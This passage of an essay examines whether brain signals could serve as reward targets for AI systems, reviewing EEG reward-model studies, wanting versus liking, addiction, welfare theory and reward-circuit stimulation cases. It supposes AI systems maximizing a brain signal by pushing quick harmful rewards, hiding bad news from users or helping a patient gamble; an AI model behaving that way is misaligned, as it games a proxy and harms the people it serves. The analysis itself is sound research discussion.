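Adding brain activity to all the other data reduced the forecast error from 61 to 51 percent. This is a substantial gain over a realistic baseline, even though the brain data came from a convenience sample of students who didn't resemble the retailer's customers. But the test covered only 17 products. Moving the date that separated old products from new ones by four weeks cut the error of the brain-only forecast from 60 to 37 percent, and that of the simplest forecast from 84 to 60 percent. Brain data still helped, but the exact figures depend heavily on which products were in the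 test.

The study also shows why a model's fit to old data is misleading. A model combining the survey with brain activity had an error of 50 percent on the products used to build it, making it one of the best models. Its error on new products was 85 percent, slightly higher than the error from predicting the average sales of earlier products.

The effects were inconsistent in direction, which is a concern for using the signal as a target. Higher activity in the ventral striatum went with lower sales when people first saw a product, but with higher sales once the price was also on the screen. The first result may partly reflect how the model was built, because it describes the effect of striatal activity at a given level of insula activity, and the two may rise together. But the insula results were inconsistent too, since higher activity there went with higher sales of groceries but with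 less funding in earlier work on crowdfunding and small online loans.

A forecaster can handle this by fitting a new model for each market. An AI system trained to raise striatal activity would need a rule for when a rise is a good sign, and a rule learned from crowdfunding could be wrong for food.

### EEG decoders for AI systems

Zhang and colleagues built an EEG decoder for AI-generated images. It was right 80.7 percent of the time for ten people, compared with 50 percent for guessing, after the researchers dropped inconsistent ratings. The decoder used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before each person pressed a button to give a rating. Someone casually looking at pictures doesn't press a button, so a product would have to find the moment of judgment another way.

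Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a prediction without brain data. They could easily have produced one, since they evaluated the image generators with automated measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. If those measures predicted satisfaction 80 percent of the time, the EEG data would add little.

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, do include this comparison. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. A language model received two sentences and had to identify the more positive one, with or without the EEG from people reading them. Guessing would be right half the time. They tried two versions of the model, a base version and one trained to follow instructions:

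| Input | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The gain from EEG over text alone is 3.6 points for one version and 2.5 for the other. Comparing EEG with noise overstates the gain, making it look about twice as large, because adding noise made the predictions worse than text alone. Current language models can easily identify the more positive of two film reviews, so EEG might add nothing to a stronger text model. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that their results may not hold with larger models.

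They then used the decoder's judgments to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, models trained on human labels or on judgments from text alone. This was a small trial, with human labels for only 47 sentences. The decoder had also learned from labelled pairs, so the method reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) is the most direct test of adding brain data to a reward model. Twenty-one people wore EEG caps while they compared pairs of answers from AI systems that interpret images. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, and real EEG was consistently more useful than noise. But combining EEG with existing reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone.

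A real signal can easily fail to improve predictions. Suppose a reward model's estimate of an answer's worth is typically off by 1 point and an EEG estimate by 3 points, with unrelated errors. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to one over its squared error, so the EEG gets a weight of 10 percent. The typical error then falls from 1 to 0.95, which a study of 21 people could easily miss. If a developer weights the two equally, the error rises from 1 to 1.58.

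The best weight therefore depends on how large the errors are and how closely they are related. If a developer guesses the weight α in Donoso's objective, adding a signal that does track value could still make the reward worse.

### Value, error or sentiment

A decoder can predict a label without measuring value. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the labels were people's judgments of whether an image was satisfying, but many prompts made exact demands, such as seven ice cubes and three coins. The researchers dropped inconsistent ratings because they expected the brain's response to errors to be weaker when people were uncertain. The decoder may therefore be detecting that a picture is wrong. Detecting errors is useful for correcting pictures, but someone can notice a missing ice cube without caring, or love a picture that ignored her instructions.

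Harada and Oseki's labels have even less to do with what readers wanted. They come from a standard dataset that marks each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and the readers' task was to identify the right label. A reader who enjoys negative reviews would still be counted as preferring positive ones. The language model trained on these judgments learned to write positive text. Given the start of a review in which the reviewer asks whether we really need a 77-minute film, it continued with "Absolutely!" and began praising the players of a game.

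Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the brain. They recorded 25 people in three tasks, one of which involved a robot picking up and placing objects. A talk on this research, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, describes decoders trained to tell how well an AI agent was performing. The decoders' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67 percent with two levels of performance and 46 percent with three. These decoders detect signs that an agent is doing badly, which is again closer to error than to value. The researchers could already calculate how far each action in these tasks was from a good one, so the brain data would be useful only where this can't be calculated.

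Some EEG responses that seem to measure value may also measure surprise. Schaefer, Buratto and colleagues (2016), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity and the P300 Brain Potential*, found that one response to a price predicted whether people would buy the product. Further analysis suggested that it did so because it was sensitive to prices lower than people had expected. In the notation of the first section, the response looks more like the prediction error δ than the value V.

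According to *How Do Reference Points Influence the Representation of the N200*, another EEG marker, the N200, indicates preference when people look at one product or at two products of clearly different value, but not when the two are similar in value. An assistant would most need EEG for products of similar value, since it could probably rank very different ones without it.

### Different analysts, people and tasks

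Researchers can disagree about what the same brain recordings show. In a 2020 study, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same fMRI data from people deciding whether to accept gambles. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses about how the brain responds to gains and losses. No two teams analyzed the data in exactly the same way, and they reached conflicting conclusions on several hypotheses.

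The teams were looking for where in the brain activity follows gains and losses, not predicting choices. Prediction has an advantage here, because new choices show whether an analysis works, but researchers lose that advantage if they try many analyses on the same choices and keep the best. If a team tries 20 unrelated decoders on 50 choices between two options, and none is better than guessing, the best will typically be right about 63 percent of the time. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, used activity in a frontal and a visual region to predict choices between two food packages with an accuracy of "up to 61.2%", compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best of several results like this is likely to overstate how well a decoder would do on new choices.

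Studies of how well brain recordings predict choices are hard to compare because they differ in their methods, participants and tasks, as *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes.

How well these methods work also varies from person to person. Smith and colleagues excluded eight of their 35 participants for moving their heads more than two millimetres, despite a $10 bonus for keeping still. Their method then failed for nearly half of the people they tested individually. Zhang and colleagues' EEG decoder beat guessing for all ten of their participants, but they report that its performance is limited without calibration for each person. In the work on AI agents, fine-tuning the decoder on a small sample of a new person's data raised its average score by 17 percent with two levels of performance and by 41 percent with three.

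Calibration requires labels, so each new user would have to supply some ratings or choices before a decoder worked well for her.

Decoders have been tested least on new kinds of decision. Smith and colleagues predicted choices between new snacks from choices between other snacks, and Harada and Oseki tested their decoder on new sentences from the same set of film reviews. A general-purpose assistant might discuss recipes, tax returns and divorces. Someone would have to check the decoder separately on each topic, and a discussion of divorce may not be followed by a choice to check it against.

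## The case that a value signal does not measure a good life

Suppose a decoder correctly predicted every choice a person would make, from recipes to divorce. A higher reading for an option would mean she was more likely to choose it, but not necessarily that it would improve her life. People choose things they don't enjoy, and things they have asked their friends to keep away from them. Whether more of the signal makes someone better off depends on what the signal reflects and on what makes a life good, and neuroscience can help answer only the first question.

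### Wanting without liking

Most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure. If so, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. Rats can't report what they enjoy, so the psychologist Kent Berridge used their facial expressions as a measure. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change how rats reacted to sweetness. Berridge and his colleagues then destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward by themselves, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the taste after aversion training. Stimulating the dopamine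 system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food without any sign that they liked it more.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull toward a reward, rather than "liking", the pleasure of having it. Lip-licking is a crude measure of pleasure, but evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

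Wanting can also change without any change in how people feel. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces flash by too briefly to notice. People drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it after happy faces than after neutral ones, and they drank less and would pay less after angry faces. They reported no change in mood. Researchers train value decoders on bids like these, so a decoder could learn to register a shift in wanting that the person never felt.

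In the most extreme case, rats came to want something that hurt them. Researchers activated a rat's wanting system by stimulating its amygdala whenever the rat came across a rod that gave it mild shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A decoder trained on choices would give the rod a high value and correctly predict the rats' behavior.

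A developer could try to record liking instead of wanting, but that may be harder. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who attribute wanting to "large and robust neural systems" and liking to "smaller and fragile" ones.

### What addiction does to the reading

Addictive drugs can gradually make people want them more without liking them more. With repeated, intermittent use, some people's dopamine systems become sensitized and react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. Robinson and Berridge report that this sensitization can last for years after someone stops using the drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high but did not increase. Most people who try a drug do not become addicted to it, and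 the rate among those who try heroin is 25 to 40 percent.

In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A value signal that matched their choices would conflict with what they said the drug was worth to them.

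In *Neuroeconomics*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2008) summarizes work with Antonio Rangel in which they argue that addictive drugs break the brain's forecasting system. Suppose a drink gives someone a pleasure of 5. Normally her forecast would rise to 5 and stop, because the prediction error would then be zero. But alcohol also triggers dopamine directly, so her brain registers a pleasant surprise every time. If that surprise is never less than 1, and each drink raises the forecast by a tenth of it, then 100 drinks after reaching 5 the forecast is at least 15, even though the drink still gives a pleasure of 5.

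Bernheim and Rangel think the drinker drinks because she expects more pleasure than she will get. Robinson and Berridge think she can crave the drink even when she correctly expects little pleasure from it. In both theories, the signal overstates how much the drink will benefit her. Other researchers put more weight on habit or the distress of withdrawal, but Robinson and Berridge point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

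The reading would also depend on where she is. Flight attendants who smoke typically crave cigarettes only toward the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke.

Up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. An AI assistant asked to give such a patient more of whatever raised the value signal in her brain might help her gamble.

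### Choosing, feeling and remembering

Even without drugs, people can choose badly because they misremember. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock every morning. He never remembers the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same "decision utility" (the weight he gives them when choosing) but very different "experienced utility" (how good or bad they make him feel).

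People with normal memories make milder versions of this mistake. Patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. The average of their ratings at the worst moment and the last moments had a correlation of 0.67 with their later judgments. Duration was almost uncorrelated with those judgments (0.03), although some procedures lasted far longer than others.

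For example, if a patient's ratings are 4, 6, 8 and 8, her total discomfort is 26 and the average of her peak and final ratings is 8. Adding a fifth minute rated 2 raises the total to 28 but lowers that average to 5, so she should remember the longer procedure as less bad. Researchers tested this with 682 patients by leaving the camera in place for an extra minute in half of them. Those patients had more total discomfort but rated the procedure better.

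One of the better arguments for live recording is that it could in principle include the minutes people forget when an AI developer asks them to rate an experience afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues accept physiological measures as a supplement to people's reports of how they feel. But the signal would have to follow pleasure and pain, and the signals in earlier sections mostly follow choices and bids, which reflect decision utility. Those choices often rest on poor forecasts as well as poor memories. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, note that people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

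Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that experienced utility is all that matters, and they apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment" has made it a relevant standard. That judgment is easy to make about a minute of pointless pain, but not about a painful year spent training for a marathon.

### Three accounts of a good life

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes that if AI systems are to promote any set of values, a life that scores highly by those values should be good for the person living it. Whether such a life would be good for her depends on what makes a life good, and philosophers have three main answers.

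| Account | What makes a life go well | What it would accept from a brain recording |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling good and not feeling bad | A signal of liking, added up over the whole life |
| Satisfied preferences | Getting what one wants, perhaps only what one would want if well informed | A value signal, as evidence of what she wants |
| Objective goods | Friendship, knowledge, achievement and other goods | A signal of liking, for the pleasure on the list |

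None of them would accept B, the single number in Donoso's objective, as a measure of a good life. If B tracks the value of an option someone is considering, it is at best a forecast of pleasure, and someone who thinks only pleasure matters should care about the pleasure people actually feel. If B tracks wanting, it could stay high in a life with very little pleasure.

The preference account seems the most favourable to a value signal and the closest to how developers already work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that common training methods assume a reward or utility function can represent people's preferences. But a strong response to the thought of a promotion shows that someone wants it, not that she has got it. She may also want not to want something, like an addict who wishes the craving would stop. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a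 milder example, in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray anyway, which is weak evidence that they prefer to get fewer treats.

Objective goods are the hardest to record because many of them are not mental states. Butlin's list includes virtue, knowledge and excellence in work. For example, someone can feel sure she understands a subject and be wrong about it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and many philosophers think such a life would not be good. A brain signal that responds only to experience would not distinguish life in the machine from a real life with the same experiences.

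### Whether economics needs brains

Economists have had a version of this argument since the early 2000s. In 2004, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that economics needs to study the brain. In their view, economists had learned a lot by looking inside firms, which they once treated as black boxes, and could do the same with consumers' minds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Bernheim, who puts himself between the two sides, explains why many economists agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer. Economists can learn how a tax affects spending by looking at what people buy, and they have done well enough without studying the engineering inside factories. A model of the brain also contains black boxes of its own, so Bernheim compares the project to opening a Russian doll.

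Most economists who study welfare follow the rule that if someone would choose A over B, then A is better for her. An advantage of this rule is that nobody else decides what is good for her. Bernheim accepts it and doubts that a brain measure could replace it. The brain has several motivational systems, so researchers would have to show that they had measured everything relevant to well-being and nothing else. They would then have to decide how to combine the signals, including over time, and they couldn't determine the right method from the readings alone. Suppose going out tonight would give someone a reading of 6 today and 2 tomorrow, and staying in would give her 4 and 5. If the readings are added together, staying in is better, by 9 to 8. But if today's reading already includes everything she anticipates about tomorrow, adding them counts tomorrow twice, and going out is better, by 6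 to 4.

Bernheim's deeper objection is that brain activity can't be interpreted as a measure of welfare until someone links it to something else. Researchers call a brain response pleasure because people who have it report pleasure or are doing something enjoyable. Brain regions, he writes, "are not etched with such labels". If economists can measure that other thing, they should use it directly to assess welfare, and if they can't, they have no way to check the brain measure. He concludes that when someone chooses A over B in every situation but B scores higher on the brain measure, we should suspect the measure.

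This seems too strict. Scientists had no independent access to temperature when they built the first thermometers, and they made progress by looking for instruments that agreed with each other. Kahneman and colleagues hope to measure pleasure in a similar way, from what reports, facial expressions and bodily responses have in common. Bernheim rejects this too, arguing that a collection of unchecked measures is still unchecked. He may be right that such a collection could never prove a person's settled choice wrong, but it could give her a good reason to reconsider.

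Bernheim does see a use for brain data when people's choices conflict. A recovering alcoholic, for example, drinks whenever he is with drinkers, but at other times would gladly commit himself to not drinking. Bernheim would follow the commitment, because evidence about dopamine suggests that being with drinkers distorts the alcoholic's forecast of how much he will enjoy a drink. Brain data might also help when people have no choice to make. Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel were working on ways to predict from brain responses what people would pay to prevent an oil spill. In both cases, choice remains the standard, and the brain data help to interpret or predict it.

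Some neuroeconomists hope to find a real quantity in the brain that deserves the name utility, which the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli calls "true utility" and argues against. As Petracca (2022) summarizes his argument in *The utility of goods or actions?*, the brain measure was supposed to clarify what economists meant by decision utility and experienced utility, but it only added another loosely defined quantity. Petracca's own subject is an example, since neuroeconomists have disagreed about whether the brain values a peach or the act of reaching for it. A welfare measure based on one could rank options differently from a measure based on the other.

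### The step that no recording supplies

Zhu, a student at University College London, distinguishes three things that are easily confused: the neural data, the computational model used to interpret them as quantities such as value or prediction error, and a welfare criterion. Better data can improve the model, but the criterion always needs a separate argument.

Zhu's model of addiction shows where that argument comes in. It treats a person's working scale of value as a mixture of two others:

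value in use = λ × (long-run value) + (1 − λ) × (short-run value)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when she meets a cue, such as a bar. Suppose staying sober has a long-run value of 10 and a short-run value of 0, while drinking has a long-run value of 2 and a short-run value of 10. At home, with λ at 0.7, sobriety scores 7 and drinking 4.4. If λ drops to 0.4 at the bar, drinking scores higher, at 6.8 to 4.

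Neuroscience could show that λ fell because of the cue, but someone must still decide which choice was the mistake, as with the woman who locked her video app. Bernheim makes that decision for the alcoholic, and most people would agree with him. They would agree less often about a monk tempted to leave his monastery, or about whether an addict should quit a drug or use it in moderation. Zhu warns that an AI system designed to maximize activity in the striatum could push people toward quick rewards that harm their long-run welfare.

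Zhu's conclusion is hard to reject, but it applies to every other measure too. Treating choices, ratings or reported happiness as welfare also requires a value judgment. So the argument shows that developers who record brain signals must still choose a standard of welfare, but not that these signals are worse than the ones developers already use.

### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of value signals can point out that people usually want food because they enjoy it, and friends because friends make them happy. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally goes along with how rewarding something is, and that the known exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. The experiment with hidden faces is an exception in ordinary adults, but a small one. Robinson and Berridge now think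 that some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug. This is more worrying for developers because experience alone might be enough to cause this sensitization.

Another option is to choose a better target within the brain. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts associated with past rewards, which the brain marks with positive or negative feeling. He would prioritize what people like over what they merely want, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also argues that to handle new situations, AI systems need to know why people value things. For example, American landowners once owned all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the courts limited that right, presumably because landowners lost little and everyone gained air travel. Neither a record of landowners' earlier preferences nor a single number from the vmPFC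 would have justified that decision. This is a reason to study how people's values are organized rather than to maximize B.

Butlin considers a person's reward function as a target, which is more basic than any momentary signal. He defines it as her innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are rewards, and injury and illness are penalties. She has to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. Butlin regards the reward function as her most fundamental set of values because her other values develop from these rewards and depend on her circumstances.

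A life high in such rewards might well be good. It would contain plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real friends and family, good relationships. It might also include knowledge and achievement, which seem the most likely things to be missing, because psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake. Some researchers propose that this is because making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-reward life would include developing one's abilities too.

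This is the best case for a brain-based target, but Butlin acknowledges its weaknesses. The brain produces its own reward signals from what it perceives, so on one view of where the learner ends and its environment begins, a life of direct brain stimulation would count as high in reward. Some patients have stimulated themselves repeatedly when given the means. How reward relates to pleasure is also uncertain. People seem to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, and people may not have reward functions at all. The case also depends heavily on the assumption that social rewards require real friends, but an AI companion might provide many of the same rewards without being a real friend.

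Butlin's proposal also requires working out the reward function, which is much harder than recording a response to a video. A reading of B would mix innate rewards with everything a person has learned to want.

### Things a person never experiences

Many things people care about happen out of their sight. A woman may want her daughter to be happy after she herself is dead, and no recording of her brain could show whether that happened. While she is alive, her brain responds to what she believes, so a letter saying that her daughter is well would produce the same response whether or not it was true.

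On the pleasure account, a false letter is as good for her as a true one, provided she never finds out and it does no harm later. The false letter does not benefit her on the preference account, because she wanted her daughter to be well, not just to believe that she was. Most people would side with the preference account, and would object to an assistant that kept bad news from them to keep their brain readings from falling.

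The oil spill raises the same problem for public decisions. Brain responses to pictures of a ruined coast might be good evidence of how much people care about it. But a government trying to maximize the responses themselves could do so by suppressing news of spills. Zhu adds that a strong response to environmental damage doesn't by itself justify stricter protection, because someone has to decide whether guilt or awe should count as part of people's welfare. Some values may not show up in the recording. Petracca cites work suggesting that decisions based on moral values, rather than on how desirable something is, do not involve the OFC's value signals.

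### Comparing one person with another

Suppose an assistant has to choose one film for a couple. It can't just add up their brain signals, because the strength of a recording also depends on factors such as skull thickness or, in fMRI, how the blood vessels respond.

An assistant serving two people could score each person's evenings from 0 for their worst to 100 for their best. But if one is a woman with chronic pain, her scale might run from agony to comfort, while the other person's runs from mild boredom to mild interest. The assistant would then give up 50 points of her pain relief for 51 points of his entertainment. Measuring value in dollars instead would favour whoever has more money. If he would pay $20 to watch a film and she could afford only $10 for an evening without pain, a decoder trained on their bids would put his film first.

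Kahneman and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing feelings between people. They think the natural neutral point between pleasure and pain, like the point at which water feels neither hot nor cold, can help match one person's scale with another's. In the colonoscopy research, observers estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak and end of those estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that people use pain scales in similar ways, although a patient who hid her pain from the observer might also understate it afterwards.

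No comparable test seems to exist for brain signals. Even finding the neutral point would be difficult, because the vmPFC signal may not fall below its resting level when things go badly.

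## What happened when reward circuits were stimulated directly

Since the 1950s, researchers have passed electric current through the reward circuits of animals and people. These experiments are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when someone raises the brain's value signal without improving the world. A false letter saying that a sick daughter had recovered could cheer her mother up, and an electrode in the mother's brain might do the same without the letter. The test is only approximate because most of the researchers did not record a value signal during stimulation, but they did observe what their subjects chose and what they neglected.

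### Rats at the lever

The psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had earlier received stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and they published the discovery in 1954. The rat worked for the stimulation energetically and persistently, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. Nobody definitively verified the electrode's location, but an X-ray suggested that its tip was in or near the septal area, close to the middle of the brain. Fibres from this area run into the medial forebrain bundle, and in later experiments rats pressed a lever especially vigorously to stimulate that bundle.

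Rats will choose direct stimulation of their reward circuits over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*, and a recent burst of it makes them work harder for the next. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the first 25 years of this research, notes that animals sometimes stimulate themselves to exhaustion.

As with the rats that kept touching the shock rod, a decoder trained on these choices would give the lever a high value. It would rank the lever above food, even though the lever gave the rat nothing it needed to stay alive.

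### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating the brains of people with schizophrenia in the 1950s. He thought the illness was a disorder of emotion, so he chose regions he believed were linked to emotion, including the septal area. His patients reported pleasure, but their illness did not respond well, and early complications such as infections and seizures were common (*The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*). A few patients also had immediate relief from chronic pain. When another researcher, Gol, tried septal stimulation in 1966, it controlled pain in only one of six patients, and doctors mostly abandoned the site (*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*).

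In 1963 Heath's group let a 35-year-old man stimulate his own brain using a lever and a button. He had electrodes in eight brain structures, each of which the researchers had labelled "rewarding" or "aversive", and they kept changing which electrodes the controls activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) points out that Heath's published paper doesn't say that the man agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. It classifies the experiment as mind control, which it defines as intentionally changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without consent.

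They draw the same conclusion about an experiment by José Delgado and his collaborators, who were trying to treat a man's epilepsy. The patient was reserved, but thirty seconds after the researchers stimulated his caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, he began to talk more than twice as much, and then to joke and sing loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes. The researchers may have caused it by accident the first time, but they produced it in three sessions and did not document that he wanted it.

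Heath's paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that the patients stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Their button presses were therefore a poor measure of how good the current felt, which fits the later distinction between wanting and liking.

Robert Heath's most notorious experiment came in 1972. He had implanted electrodes in the brain of a 24-year-old gay man with suicidal depression and epilepsy, and he tested whether pleasurable stimulation would lead the man to have sex with a female prostitute. It did, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls the study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy.

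Apart from the ethics, Heath's work is weak evidence about pleasure. His patients were seriously ill and depended for their care on the people asking them how the current felt.

### A woman with her own dial

The best-documented case of compulsive self-stimulation began as a treatment for pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in a nucleus of her right thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations. She could turn on the current and adjust its strength herself. Soon after the operation, she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she left it on at 75 percent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the bursts never led to orgasm.

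At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued even though the stimulation had several times caused a dangerously fast heart rhythm. According to the case report passages quoted by Mind Hacks, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and had become almost completely inactive over two years.

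Tests during stimulation found that the left side of her body became weak and numb. Her verbal abilities declined and her stress hormones rose, though her visuospatial abilities improved. Before stimulation, the right side of her brain had been using less glucose than the left, and the current reversed this difference. A monitor that checked only the balance of glucose use between the two sides would have recorded an improvement.

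Her behavior suggested that she valued the stimulation more than her family or a healthy finger. But at times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back soon after. Like the woman who locked her video app, she had conflicting preferences, and a value signal recorded while she reached for the dial would have reflected only one of them.

This is only one patient, and her electrode was not in any of the regions Donoso proposes to measure. Her case shows that people can come to use brain stimulation compulsively, but not how often this would happen. In a less alarming case from 2005, a man with Parkinson's disease discovered that switching his stimulator off and on gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of it.

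### Happiness by the volt

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons implant thin electrodes and connect them to a stimulator under the skin, and clinicians adjust the current afterwards. By 2011, more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's and other movement disorders (Schermer, 2011, *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*). The usual site for Parkinson's is the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement but is also connected to emotional circuits.

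Deep brain stimulation changes some patients' moods and impulses. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems after the operation, along with depression and anxiety, although some studies found that patients' impulse control improved. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current.

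Stimulation can also change people's desires for the better. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man whose doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, to treat his anxiety. The anxiety did not improve, but his dependence on alcohol largely went away.

A 33-year-old German man with electrodes in the same region provides an unusually clear record of what each setting did. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, and stimulation had helped. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports the results:

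| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 (the setting they chose) | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

His circumstances were the same at every voltage, but an AI system told to maximize his reported happiness, minimize his anxiety, or do both would have avoided 1 and 2 volts and probably chosen 4.

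His facial expression would have been no better a check, because he smiled hugely at 4 volts. Surgeons watch for a reflexive smile when they test electrodes. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes another patient with OCD who smiled and felt euphoric during stimulation around the nucleus accumbens. Combining reports with facial expressions, as Kahneman and colleagues hoped to do, might still measure pleasure, since the man at 4 volts probably did feel wonderful, but it would not show whether anything in his life had gone well.

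The next day he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage so that he would be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. In a 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors don't have to exceed a therapeutic setting on request, just as patients don't choose the settings of a heart pacemaker. The comparison is imperfect, because people know far more about their own moods than about their heart rhythms. Synofzik and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown that patients benefit from having their happiness raised in this way, while the operation is risky and can cost more than $100,000 with the device. They did not call the practice inherently wrong. The man eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

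Researchers who treat depression disagree about whether to stimulate reward circuits. The neurologist Helen Mayberg targets a region associated with sadness and says she aims to bring patients "from minus 10 to 0". During the first such operation, a patient said she felt as if she had just seen the first shoots of spring, and the feeling vanished when the current stopped. The lasting improvement in Mayberg's patients came gradually and did not involve euphoria. She expects people with electrodes in their reward system to demand more and more current.

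Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, says he has never seen even mild mania in his patients. He reports that the worst effect of too much current is a tingling like that from too much coffee. Stimulating a reward circuit therefore does not inevitably lead to compulsion, even though rats vigorously press a lever to stimulate this same bundle. The way the current is delivered may matter as much as the site. Portenoy's patient could turn a dial whenever she liked, while Schläpfer's team chose the settings for its patients.

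### Wishes with the current on and off

Stimulation can change the judgment a patient uses to decide whether to continue it. The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys operated on a young woman with OCD. Her compulsions did not improve at first, but one setting suddenly made her very happy, and she asked him to leave it as it was. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

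Schermer thinks the doctor was probably right. If the woman's compulsions still kept her from working or having meaningful relationships, then a good mood did little for her life as a whole. But if she understood where her happiness came from and still judged that her life went better with it, Schermer thinks continuing the stimulation would have made her better off. It would be paternalistic to insist that she go on suffering because her doctor thought little of artificial happiness.

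The current had already altered her brain when she made the request, so it is unclear whether the request was really hers. Schermer counts a new outlook as a person's own if they know how it arose and approve of it afterwards. Other ethicists require approval beforehand. Approval afterwards is a weak test if the current can also produce the approval, but requiring it beforehand would rule out changes that people welcome only after experiencing them.

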